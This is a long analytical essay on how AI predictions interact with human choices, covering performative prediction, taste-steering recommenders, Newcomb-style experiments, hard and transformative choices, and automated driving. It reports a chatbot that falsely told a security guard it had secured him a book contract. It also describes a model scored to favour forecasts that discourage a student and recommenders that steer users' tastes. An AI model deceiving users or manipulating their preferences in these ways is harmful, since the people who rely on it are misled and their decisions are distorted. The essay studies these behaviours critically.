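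The proof can be drawn in a square, with the published forecast along the bottom and the resulting vote up the side, both running from 0 to 1. The forecast equals the result on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. Any unbroken curve within the square from the left edge to the right edge starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. It must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast comes true. The contrary applicant's curve has no such point because it jumps over the diagonal at 0.5.

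A smooth response to changes in a published prediction is more plausible for a crowd than for one person. If each voter would switch sides at a slightly different published figure, the vote total changes smoothly as the figure changes, even though each voter switches abruptly. A person choosing between two jobs may have a single threshold at which they switch. Even for a whole economy, a correct public prediction may not exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that this can happen in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless the forecaster bases the statistical prediction on a very narrow class of data.

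### Models that change their own data

Machine learning developers long ignored this feedback. They assumed that their data came from a fixed source and looked for the model that fitted it best. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption and founded the study of *performative prediction*, in which a model's predictions change the people it makes predictions about. The 1954 papers dealt with a single forecast that affected a market or an electorate, whereas here a model makes a separate prediction for each person, and people's combined reactions change the data that developers collect next.

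Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe two standards for such a model. A model is *stable* if, once it is in use, no other model would fit the resulting data better. It is *optimal* if no other model would have a smaller error when used in its place. Developers can check stability with the data they have, but to check optimality they would need to know how people would react to models nobody has tried.

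The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model on the latest batch and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much the data change when the model changes, $\gamma$ how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and $\beta$ how much the error's slope changes when the data change. The college's corrections behaved the same way, converging for Ana and Beth, whose risk moved by half as much as the announcement, but going back and forth forever when $g(p) = 1 - p$.

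A stable model can still be bad. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stability to an echo chamber, because the data never contradict the model even though a better one may exist. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which stable models are arbitrarily worse than the best available model.

Rewarding accuracy does not solve the problem either. Forecasters are usually graded with *proper* scoring rules, which give an honest probability the best expected score as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that when forecasts do affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is often not a fixed point.

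A third student, Cara, shows how this could do harm. If the announced forecast is $p$, her risk of dropping out is $g(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$, so the accurate forecast is 0.6. A common scoring rule penalises the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting dropping out as 1 and staying as 0. Announcing 0.6 has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Announcing that she is certain to drop out raises her risk to 0.8, for an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. The false forecast scores better because it makes her more likely to drop out, which makes the outcome easier to predict. A developer who selected models purely by their scores in use could therefore choose one that discouraged students like Cara, without intending to.

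### Recommenders that change tastes

The same thing can happen with preferences. Villiger cites the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin's point that a system for predicting what people like can become more accurate by anticipating their tastes better, or by changing their tastes to match its predictions. Suppose a viewer moderately enjoys a thriller that Netflix recommended. The algorithm could then recommend another kind of film or more thrillers. If it recommended more thrillers, she would probably watch them rather than search thousands of titles for something better. Psychologists have found that repeated exposure to something tends to make people like it more, so after a few months she might come to prefer thrillers, which would make the original prediction correct.

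Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two routes *learning* and *steering*, and separate them with an identity. Let $\phi$ be the model in use now, $\theta$ its replacement, and $D(\phi)$ and $D(\theta)$ the data that arise under each. Then

$$\underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta))}_{\text{error once in use}} = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{error on current tastes}} + \underbrace{\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))}_{\text{effect of steering}}$$

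Suppose a service's current film recommender is wrong about 30 films in every 100. A replacement would be wrong about 25 if people's tastes stayed the same, but after a year of use it is wrong about only 15. The replacement makes 15 fewer errors, 5 because it has learned people's tastes better and 10 because it has steered those tastes, if nothing else changed them during the year. The service's accuracy figures would show only the total drop from 30 to 15.

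Sharadin's point is about what could happen, and neither it nor the identity shows how much real recommenders change people's tastes. To measure that, a service could withhold recommendations from randomly chosen users for a year and compare their tastes with everyone else's. Without such a comparison, a rising success rate is ambiguous evidence that machines will come to know what people want better than people do, because part of the rise may come from people coming to want what the machine offers.

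### Predictions a person can defeat

The contrary applicant needs somebody to tell her the forecast before she can defy it. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a person like her could be unpredictable even if nobody told her anything. He called such a person "contrapredictive" because she cares more about proving the predictor wrong than about which option she gets. In the earlier job example, A was worth 52.5 to the applicant after she reconsidered, and B was worth 50, so she is contrapredictive if surprising the predictor is worth more than 2.5 to her. Had the jobs been worth 80 and 20, surprising the predictor would have to be worth more than 60, so contrariness should matter most when the options are close in value.

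In Scriven's argument, a person choosing between jobs A and B wants to defy the predictor. She has the same information as the predictor and enough computing power to work out what it implies. If it implies that she will take A, she takes B, and if it implies B, she takes A. The information therefore gives either a false prediction or none. Keeping the prediction secret does not help, because she can work it out for herself.

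Scriven's argument is weakest for forecasting tools where it assumes that the person knows everything the predictor knows. Scriven accepts that a prediction can succeed if she wrongly believes she does. Hardly anyone knows what data a large company holds about them, let alone what its models infer from it. The calculations are also a problem, because if the predictor has to work out what she will conclude, and she has to work out what the predictor will conclude, neither can finish until the other has. If she is told the forecast, she needs neither the data nor the calculations, so her power to defeat predictions depends mainly on whether they are disclosed to her.

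A machine can also be built to do the opposite of what is predicted. For example, one could wire a lamp to switch on whenever a computer predicts that it will stay off, and to stay off whenever the computer predicts that it will switch on. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* points out that such a device is physically possible even if every event has a prior cause. The encyclopedia article *Self Prediction* makes a similar point and suggests that the predictor could work from a dungeon or a distant planet, with no time to reveal the prediction. The lamp would then be perfectly predictable, because it could not respond to the prediction.

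In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), the brain researcher Donald MacKay argues that a prediction of a person's choice can be true for onlookers without logically committing her to accept it. By contrast, anyone who accepts astronomers' theory and data is logically committed to accepting the date they calculate for an eclipse. Suppose a scientist could calculate a woman's next choice from the state of her brain. If she came to believe the prediction, her brain would no longer be in the state the scientist had described. The scientist could allow for this and produce a prediction that would be correct if she believed it. But that prediction might be false if she did not believe it, so she would not be making a mistake by rejecting it.

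This applies to Ana, because the forecast of 0.4 is accurate if she believes it. If she dismissed it and acted as though she had heard a forecast of zero, her risk would be 0.2, and she would have been right to dismiss it. The argument doesn't apply when belief has no effect on the outcome. For example, a man with an inherited disease still has it if he doubts the diagnosis.

### Deliberating about a choice while predicting it

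Even a forecast that nobody wants to defy may be hard to use while choosing. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), the philosopher Isaac Levi argues that a person cannot treat an act as open to her and also assign a probability to doing it. His argument relies on a common way of measuring how strongly someone believes something, which is to take the highest price she would pay for a bet on it and divide that by the prize. Suppose the applicant prefers job A to job B, and someone offers her a bet that pays $100 if she takes job A. She can accept the bet and then take job A, so she loses nothing by paying any price up to $100. By this measure, she is certain that she will take job A. But then job B is no longer a serious possibility, and she has nothing to deliberate about.

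Levi argues that she would have no use for such a probability, because she chooses by comparing the jobs. He does not claim that having one would be contradictory. He also limits his argument to the choice she is making now, so she can still sensibly estimate how likely she is to resign next year.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz argues that bets are a poor measure of how likely a person thinks she is to take job A while she is still deciding. Being offered a bet that she will take the job can itself give her a reason to take it, so the price she would pay does not reveal how likely she thought it was beforehand. And if she doubts that she would follow through, she may refuse to pay $100 for a bet that could at best return her $100. Levi replies that, while she is deliberating, betting and taking the job are a single option under her control, so she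 has no reason to doubt that she would follow through.

Rabinowicz also thinks such probabilities can be useful. Someone who is very unlikely to choose an unattractive option can spend less time thinking about it. Noticing which way one is leaning can also change what one prefers, as when a man realises he is about to accept an offer and feels dismay. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) sides with Rabinowicz. It rejects many of the main arguments for Levi's claim and suggests further uses for these probabilities.

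James Joyce, a philosopher of decision theory, goes further and holds that people need beliefs about their own acts to see those acts as under their control. Liu and Price (2019) report in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* that he treats these beliefs as self-fulfilling. As the applicant comes to see job A as better, she grows more confident that she will choose it, and that confidence is itself evidence that she will. Yet Joyce agrees with Levi that "I'm likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. He also thinks that a person deliberating may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do.

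Liu and Price conclude that the two sides differ mostly over words, since Joyce calls a belief what others would call an intention. They imagine a phone assistant that uses its owner's purchases and restaurant bookings to estimate what he will do next. Both sides can accept that it could do this well, but they disagree about how he could use the estimate while making up his mind.

Suppose a digital twin gives a job applicant an 80% chance of taking job A. Even if the figure is accurate, it isn't a reason to take the job. It might lead her to a reason, for example if she learns that the twin predicts she will enjoy the work. She might also realise from it that she is about to accept out of habit. A forecast of her later behaviour can be a reason for or against taking a job, because she isn't choosing that behaviour now. Someone who never manages to save should take that into account before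 becoming a freelancer.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates why a prediction cannot replace a choice with a thought experiment. Scientists implant a chip that controls a volunteer's thoughts, then tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime. She can predict the walk from what they told her. If she decided to go for a walk herself, she would also expect to go, but her expectation would be based on her reasons for walking.

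### Giving up a sure dollar because of a prediction

Many people take account of the mere fact that someone has forecast their choice, though they should ignore it if a forecast is no reason to choose as predicted. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four online studies that tested this with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

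Participants saw two boxes and could take both or only box B. Box A always held $1. They learned that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that box B held $3 if the system had predicted they would take only B and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. They did not know the prediction and could not change what was in the boxes.

| | AI predicted "only B" | AI predicted "both" |
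|---|---|---|
| Takes only B | $3 | $0 |
| Takes both | $4 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking only B, whichever choice the AI predicted, so someone who reasons about what her choice can cause takes both. Someone who treats her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted may instead take only B, because she expects $3 from that and $1 from taking both.

In the first study, 41 of 100 participants took only box B when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel filled the box. The gap was larger in the second study of 601 people, where about 15% gave up the dollar with a random generator and 45% with an AI. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no clear difference, as 42% of those participants gave up the dollar, even though the researchers had instructed the chatbot to ask personal questions and then say that it knew what the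 participant would do.

Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado calculate an odds ratio of 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). The odds are the number of people who gave up the dollar divided by the number who did not, so the pooled figure does not mean that 3.39 times as many people gave it up. The first study alone has an odds ratio of (41/59) / (26/74), or about 2.

No AI predicted anything, so the effect came entirely from what participants believed. In the first study, the program put $3 in box B for everyone in the AI group, so each person who left box A lost a dollar. In the second study, participants in the AI groups thought, on average, that the AI's prediction would match their choice about 62% of the time, although nobody had told them anything about its accuracy.

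Naito and Shirado do not call the behaviour irrational, because some philosophers defend evidential reasoning. Under their own model of that reasoning, however, the AI's accuracy must be above two-thirds for taking only box B to have the higher expected payoff. At 62%, taking only box B is worth 0.62 × 3 = $1.86, while taking both boxes is worth 1 + 0.38 × 3 = $2.14. Some individuals will have believed the accuracy was higher, but those who took one box and those who took both did not clearly differ in how accurate they thought the AI was. Naito and Shirado suggest that the groups differed instead in whether they treated their actual choice as tied to the one the AI had predicted.

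Some participants' explanations suggest a simpler cause. One concluded from the chat that the AI would expect them to take the guaranteed dollar, so they did the opposite and took only box B. Under the rules, that prediction would have left box B empty. Either this participant chose to defy the prediction even though it meant getting nothing, or they misunderstood the game despite passing a comprehension test. Nobody knows how many others reasoned this way.

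In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each. For half, the AI always predicted "only B", and the share who took only B stayed about the same. For the rest, it always predicted "both", so anyone who took only B received nothing. The share doing so fell over the rounds but was still 30.6% in the last one, twice the 15.3% in the second study's random groups, although those people had played only once. Across both halves, the AI's apparent accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, although the program did not change. Naito and Shirado compare this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. Much of the rise could also come from people learning that an empty box pays nothing.

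The third study used imagined situations closer to ordinary life. In one, a job seeker has finished interviewing at a company that makes offers only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere. The company has already made its decision when an equally attractive firm offers her an interview. Across three such stories, participants gave up the extra benefit in 10.6% of responses when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one, and 36.6% when a human expert had. Some participants wrote that they distrusted AI or would rather have a person decide. A job seeker who declined the interview would also give up the chance to find out whether the other firm suited her better.

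## Can a machine settle what a person should value?

Forecasts of people's lives are often wrong, and announcing them can change what happens. Villiger asks what would be left for a person to decide if a tool could accurately predict what would follow from each option. He assumes that an AI system draws the right conclusions from whatever relevant data exist, and finds that the answer differs between easy, hard and transformative choices.

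A choice is easy, in his sense, if the person's values already rank the options, even if she needs time to work out the ranking. AI can make such choices more accurate and less effortful. Someone who checks a weather app gets wet less often, and carries an unneeded umbrella less often, than someone who looks at the sky. A viewer who notices that long searches usually end with a film Netflix had already recommended can accept the recommendation next time. Villiger expects preferences to become harder to predict as the options become less alike. Viewers leave plenty of evidence about which films they prefer, but very little about whether they would rather watch a film or clean the bathroom. Even so, machines are more likely to replace deliberation in easy choices than in others, because the person is only working out a ranking that a machine might find faster.

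### Options that are on a par

In a hard choice, a person's values do not rank the options even after she learns everything relevant about them. In *Human in the Loop!*, the Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang gives the example of choosing between becoming a physician and an architect. Each career is better in some respects, but neither is better overall, and they are not equally good. Chang calls such options *on a par*.

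Many people torn between the two careers would still be torn if physicians' pay rose slightly, so the careers were not equally good for them. If the careers had been exactly equal, each worth 70, the higher pay would have raised medicine to 71 and made it the better choice. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the expected value formula cannot represent parity, however accurate a machine's figures are.

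Chang thinks a person may flip a coin when she is uncertain which option is better or cannot compare them at all, but not when the options are on a par, unless she has some outside reason such as saving time. She can instead *commit* to one option by putting herself behind one of its features, which creates a new reason to choose it. She might commit to medicine because she wants to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. She could also *drift* into medicine, choosing it without making any such reason her own.

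Some other philosophers think that one career is better for her, or that the two are equal, but that she doesn't know enough to tell. The pay rise doesn't rule this out, because one extra point for medicine wouldn't sway her if her estimates could be wrong by ten. On this view, a machine that knew more could find the better career, and the choice would turn out to have been easy. An accurate forecasting tool would help to test this explanation, because ignorance could not be the reason if someone remained torn after learning everything relevant about both careers and herself.

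Villiger, who works with Chang's account, thinks AI could help people commit. A conversation with a chatbot might lead someone to a reason they had not considered, or they might recognise one in its text and adopt it. But if they asked which career to choose and just followed the answer, they would miss the point of committing, because none of their own reasons would support the choice.

### Can software recognise a hard choice?

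A system that learns from behaviour is unlikely to detect that two options are on a par. Villiger gives the example of a man for whom tennis and football are such options. If he commits to tennis, he will choose it again next week, as if he had always preferred it. If he drifts into tennis, he may play football next week, as if he were indifferent. A career tool trained on such records could rank medicine narrowly above architecture for an applicant who was free to commit to either, and she might never realise that her own commitment could have settled the choice.

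Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that the design of current AI agents is at fault, because agents that optimise several objectives at once cannot identify options that resist ranking. Goodman (2021) concludes that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. Chang is more hopeful, and wants developers to build machines that recognise hard choices and present them to people. In an interview for Cherwell's *If we keep going down this road* (2026), she says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values. Wang doubts that keeping a human involved will be enough in many settings where agents make decisions.

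Villiger suggests that software could look for choices where the options' values differ in kind, neither option dominates, and several explanations fit the data equally well. But several explanations also fit when there is too little data, so such software would flag some easy choices as hard.

### Choices that change the chooser

In a hard choice, the person can at least assess each option. In 2014 the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that some choices don't allow this. Her main example is having a first child. Paul holds that a person cannot know what being a parent is like until she becomes one, so she cannot tell how much she would value it. Parenthood may also change what she cares about. Someone who loves parties may come to prefer evenings at home with her family. A choice is *transformative* if the person cannot imagine its outcome beforehand and the outcome may change her values. A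 prospective parent using the expected value formula does not know what value to give to becoming a parent, or whether to measure it by her current values or by those she would have later.

Many philosophers disagree with Paul, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several of their objections. One is that people can learn a lot about parenthood beforehand, for example by helping to raise a much younger sibling. Paul answers that parenthood would not be transformative for someone with enough of that experience. Another objection involves a hypothetical mystery box. Everyone who has looked inside had a good experience, though nobody can describe it, so it seems rational to look without knowing what it will be like.

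A woman with a reliable forecast that she would value parenthood would be in the same position as someone standing in front of the box. Paul replies that she would then be relying on a value that came from elsewhere, rather than choosing parenthood for what it would be like for her. Paul wants such choices to be *authentic*, meaning that the person acts on reasons whose importance she can grasp from her own point of view. The mystery box is therefore a good answer to the claim that she cannot choose rationally, but a weaker answer to the claim that she cannot choose authentically.

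Villiger doubts that the data for such a forecast could exist. Researchers could ask parents how much they value being parents, but a 70 on one person's scale means nothing on another's. A reading of 70 on an unfamiliar thermometer is similarly useless without two fixed points. If it shows 32 when water freezes and 212 when it boils, then 70 is (70 − 32)/180, or 21%, of the way between them, which is 21°C. Villiger sees no such fixed points for translating one person's values into another's.

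Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" would be easier to collect, but people may understand the words differently, and liking is only part of value. Past choices are no substitute either, because the people who chose parenthood did not know what it would be worth to them. These problems are serious obstacles to an exact figure, but some forecasts would still be useful. The woman would learn something important, even without a common scale, if 95% of the parents most like her wished they had stayed childless.

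### Would a simulated future help?

Register and colleagues accept much of Paul's account of the problem but are more optimistic about solving it. They argue that a digital life model could ease three problems with relying on statistics and other people's accounts: what is true of others may not be true of the person deciding, descriptions from outside do not convey what a life is like from within, and the person's values may change.

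An average over all parents can hide large differences, so a model that used the woman's own history and circumstances could fit her better by comparing her with a much narrower group. Villiger objects that the prediction would still not come from her own values. Suppose the model counts how often she watches videos of babies. To predict anything from that count, it needs a generalisation, such as that people who watch more of these videos value parenthood more, and the evidence for that comes from other people. A rule could be drawn from her own past instead, such as that she tends to enjoy whatever she has written about warmly, but it would not be about parenthood.

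*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) poses a similar dilemma for tools that predict incapacitated patients' wishes. If a patient's emails reveal what she wanted, her relatives would do better to see the emails, with their dates and context. Otherwise, the tool falls back on patterns in the population. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), three of whom also proposed the digital life model, reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that critics should judge these tools against the alternatives, not against certainty. They also cite the machine-learning study of treatment preferences mentioned earlier, in which accuracy reached 70.6%.

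The dilemma shows that such a tool does not directly detect a person's own values. But it does not show that the prediction would be inaccurate, and doctors also generalise from other patients when they make a prognosis. Register and colleagues therefore have the better argument about fit in principle, but in practice the digital twins described earlier became hardly more accurate when researchers gave them hundreds of a person's own answers.

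The digital life model's accounts from a future self are meant to convey what a life is like to live, perhaps by likening parenthood to a combination of things the woman has already experienced. Register and colleagues concede that even rich descriptions may not capture how an experience feels. Villiger asks why a simulated parent should do better than a real one who used to be much like the woman, and this is hard to answer because the real parent has had the experience. Changing "she" to "I" makes a description more vivid without adding information, and there was some evidence in the avatar trial described earlier that people moved towards whichever future they met.

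### The Russian nobleman

Register and colleagues illustrate the problem of changing values with a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian nobleman will inherit a great estate. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he expects to become more conservative as he ages. So he signs a document that will give the land away and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

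Suppose he had a perfect digital life model. It shows, correctly, that by the age of 60 he will think his youthful socialism foolish, whatever happens to the land. The two outcomes might be worth this much to him:

| | By his values now | By his values at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Give the land away | 90 | 10 |
| Keep the land | 20 | 80 |

The model has given him the right-hand column, but he also has to decide how much that column should count. If his present values have a weight of $w$ and his later ones a weight of $1-w$, the totals are

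$$\text{give away: } 90w + 10(1-w) \qquad \text{keep: } 20w + 80(1-w)$$

He should give the land away if $w$ is above 0.5 and keep it if it is below 0.5. He cannot learn what $w$ should be from any fact about his future. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has developed a far more sophisticated method of weighting past, present and future values. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objects that this method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. The totals also make sense only if both columns use the same scale, so the thermometer problem arises even within one life.

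Register and colleagues suggest that a person ask whether a possible future self's values are a legitimate development of their present values or a break with them. Someone may correctly predict that she would be happy in a cult and still have good reason not to join. By contrast, a patient with severe depression might accept some change in her values from a carefully controlled psychedelic treatment, because the benefits outweigh the risk of no longer recognising herself. Register and colleagues think vivid accounts from possible future selves would help people tell such cases apart, and they cite research suggesting that imagining a future self can help people feel closer to that self and endorse it more easily.

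That effect would be a danger for the nobleman, because a sympathetic account by a contented landowner could weaken the ideals he is trying to protect without giving him any reason to think the landowner is right. The model could help him more by showing what causes his views to change. If they shifted only in the simulations where he moved to the estate, he could stay in the city.

### Missing data or insufficient data?

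Villiger argues that we lack the data needed to predict how much a particular person would value the outcome of a transformative choice. He also argues that even complete data would not determine the rational choice, because data cannot settle how much present and future preferences ought to count.

Register and colleagues disagree with him about the data. They think richer personal records and better models might produce useful, if rough, forecasts of how someone's values would change, and they want researchers to build prototypes to test this. They do not claim such forecasts would be sufficient. In their design, the system would present trade-offs without resolving them, and the person would decide whether she could endorse the values she might come to hold.

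Much of the remaining difference between the papers comes from how they define success. Villiger asks whether AI can make a rational choice possible where none was before. Register and colleagues ask whether AI would help people choose better than they do now using statistics, friends' accounts and imagination. A digital life model could improve on all three of these sources, and the nobleman would still have no value for $w$.

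### Is it better to choose for oneself?

He could let a machine pick the value of $w$ too. Whether he would lose anything depends on why choosing for oneself matters. If it matters only as a means to good outcomes, because people usually know their own lives best, then he has no reason to choose for himself once a machine chooses better. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* sets out a strong version of this argument, in which human intuitions evolved for small tribes, so a system that could handle the trade-offs of a complex society might deserve deference, especially on decisions that affect future generations.

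On another view, choosing is part of what makes a life one's own. The philosopher David Enoch holds that an autonomous life is better because it is autonomous, other things being equal. Other things are often not equal, so this view does not imply that people should decide everything themselves. Suppose a machine would find a woman a job worth 90 units of value more to her than the one she would find alone. If making the choice herself is worth 50 units to her, she should defer to the machine, but if it is worth 100, she should not. For some decisions, such as choosing a dentist, few people would place a very high value on making the choice themselves.

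In an experiment by Oktar and Lombrozo, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people imagined choosing between two romantic partners. One was the better match according to a method they believed to be accurate, and the other was someone with whom they felt an intangible rapport. They strongly favoured the second and saw the choice as a matter of authenticity. What people say about an imagined romance is limited evidence of what they would do, but the result suggests that many would resist a machine's choice of partner even if they trusted its accuracy. It also suggests that people can regard a choice as entirely their own without deliberating about it, since they favoured intuition over deliberation when they thought authenticity was at stake.

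Taking advice does not make a choice any less one's own. People follow doctors' recommendations about surgery and friends' advice about jobs without feeling that someone else is running their lives. Villiger cites an argument that it does not matter whether a reason came from a doctor, a patient or a language model, as long as the people deciding can evaluate it and reach their own conclusion. If so, AI advice is not objectionable merely because a machine produced it.

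But the comparison with doctors and friends holds only under certain conditions. A patient who lets a surgeon choose the technique has usually decided for herself that walking without pain is worth months of recovery. She can ask for reasons and get a second opinion. Someone who asks a chatbot what she should want from life, and acts on the answer without finding a reason in it that she accepts, has let the chatbot choose her goal as well as the means. Refusing all help has a drawback too. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) warns that people may lose agency because complex decisions overwhelm them, or lose autonomy because someone else controls how an AI system frames their options.

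### Advice about education, work and migration

People can also lose authorship while they appear to be choosing freely. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) takes the word *opting* from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who uses it to mean knowingly making a large choice that is hard to reverse, while aware of the life one is giving up. She contrasts it with *converting*, in which a person is coerced into new values, and *drifting*, in which a person takes small steps and is committed before she notices. (Chang's drifter, by contrast, chooses intentionally.) Ji's *illusion of opting* occurs when an AI system leads someone to convert or drift through what looks like a free choice.

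Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, claimed to have negotiated a contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and 30% royalties, and sent him to meet an agent who did not exist. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. A more ordinary example is a student who chooses computer science because AI seems to make the degree valuable, even though AI is also automating the simple programming tasks that junior staff used to do.

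Neither example quite establishes a new kind of harm. False promises explain what happened to the guard, and students trained for declining trades long before AI. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets have always shaped people's ambitions, but thinks the distinctive danger is that a system can quickly turn a vague interest into a finished plan, before the person has tried it or compared it with anything else. This is plausible, but Ji does not measure how often it happens. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, treats expressions of regret or resentment as signs that someone has acted against their own values. This measure would miss people whose values a system had changed, because they would be content with what they did.

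One of Ji's three demands of systems that advise on such decisions is *existential honesty*, which means disclosing what a prediction cannot settle. A system that estimates a student's chance of admission and her likely salary should also explain which idea of success it assumes and which alternatives it has made less visible. It should make clear that it cannot predict what living that life will come to mean to her.

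*Ecological rationality* means fitting advice to people's circumstances. Someone with savings and well-informed relatives can treat a recommendation to move abroad as one opinion among several. Someone without them may have no other guidance, and a mistake could use up money and years that she cannot replace. Ji therefore wants developers to stop assuming that all users have settled preferences, reversible options and an equal ability to recover from mistakes.

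Under *counterfactual reparation*, companies and institutions would have to help people whom their advice had misled. They would record the assumptions behind each recommendation, let people revisit decisions, and support those who wanted to return to an option they had given up. A university could readmit a student to a course she had left, but an emigrant who has sold her home and lost her right to return may have nothing to go back to. She would gain more from another of Ji's proposals, that systems keep showing people the alternatives until they commit to a choice.

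## What happened to the driver's judgement as driving was automated?

Driving is a useful test of the argument that people will stop deliberating, because machines already do part of the driving and researchers have measured some of the effects. Gooen also borrowed his levels of automation from self-driving cars. A driver makes at least three decisions: where to go, which route to take, and how to control the car from moment to moment.

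| | Where to go | Which route | Control of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car, paper map | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Satellite navigation | Driver | Software proposes, driver can ignore it | Driver |
| Partial automation | Driver | Driver, often with satellite navigation | Software steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches |
| Driverless taxi | Passenger | Software | Software, with occasional advice from remote staff |

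### Satellite navigation and knowing the way

Satellite navigation (sat-nav) gives advice, in the sense used earlier. It recommends a route, usually the quickest, and a driver who would rather follow the coast has to overrule it. Many people take this advice selectively. Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025), in *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, surveyed 895 British drivers aged 65 or over. About 82% used sat-nav, but only one in eight of those users turned it on for most or all of their journeys. Most users followed its directions all the way to a new destination, but 12% did so on a familiar route.

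People who use sat-nav seem to lose less knowledge of their surroundings than Harari suggests. He thinks that people who follow Google Maps stop knowing their own city. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and combined the results of 18. People who used sat-nav more tended to know less about their surroundings (a correlation of −0.18) and to rate their own sense of direction lower (−0.25). Sat-nav use accounts for only about 3% of the differences between people on the first measure and 6% on the second. The combined result for the ability to find one's way was too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

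Even the small loss of knowledge may not be due to sat-nav. All five studies that asked people about their usual sat-nav use found that heavier users knew less about their surroundings, but people who are bad at learning routes may use it more. Experiments are better evidence of cause, because the researchers control who uses the device. Of six experiments, two found that sat-nav users learned less than a comparison group, two found that they learned more, and two found no difference. Miola and colleagues also rated 69% of the studies as having a moderate to high risk of bias.

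The most direct evidence of a lasting loss comes from a small study in Montreal. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers aged 19 to 35 on virtual mazes. In one maze, eight paths led out from a central platform surrounded by mountains, trees and boulders. Participants first fetched objects from the four paths that were open. Then all eight opened, and participants had to find the remaining objects without going back down the first four. Afterwards they drew a map from memory. Drivers with more lifetime hours of sat-nav use tended to notice fewer landmarks (a correlation of −0.26) and draw poorer maps (−0.22).

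About three years later, Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used sat-nav more in the meantime had declined more at drawing the map (correlation −0.52). But the sample was very small, and only 7 of the follow-up's 22 correlations were statistically significant.

Dahmani and Bohbot argue that sat-nav caused the decline, because heavier users did not rate their own sense of direction any lower. This is weak evidence, because people's ratings in the same study were a poor guide to how well they did in the mazes. Someone with a failing spatial memory could have started to use sat-nav more without rating her sense of direction any lower.

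The effect may also depend on how people navigate. In *Habitual Use of Navigation Systems Impairs Spatial Learning Depending on Navigation Strategy* (Ying, Hilton and Fabrikant, 2026), 45 people walked two unfamiliar city routes on three days, either using a mobile map or following an experimenter. Habitual users of navigation systems learned the routes less well only if they relied on a map-based strategy, and learned the area's overall layout less well only if they walked with the mobile map.

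People who rely heavily on sat-nav probably learn somewhat less about the places they pass through, but that is a much smaller loss than being unable to find their way around their own city. Among the older drivers, Morrissey and colleagues found no link between how often people used sat-nav and their scores on objective tests of orientation and memory. Sat-nav users also drove further, averaging about 6,900 miles a year compared with 5,500 for non-users. People who travel a lot have more reason to use sat-nav, so it may not have caused the difference. If it did, it gave these drivers more choice about where to go, even though they no longer chose the route.

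### Partial automation and the driver who stops watching

SAE International, a standards body, defines six levels of driving automation. At Level 0 the driver does all the steering, braking and accelerating. At Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) leaves out systems that only warn of hazards, because they do not change the driver's role.

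A Level 3 car does all the driving in certain conditions, but somebody has to take over when the car signals. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles, that person may have only a few seconds to prepare. Level 4 cars also drive themselves only in certain conditions, but they need nobody to take over. Level 5 cars would drive themselves anywhere, but none exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research organisation.

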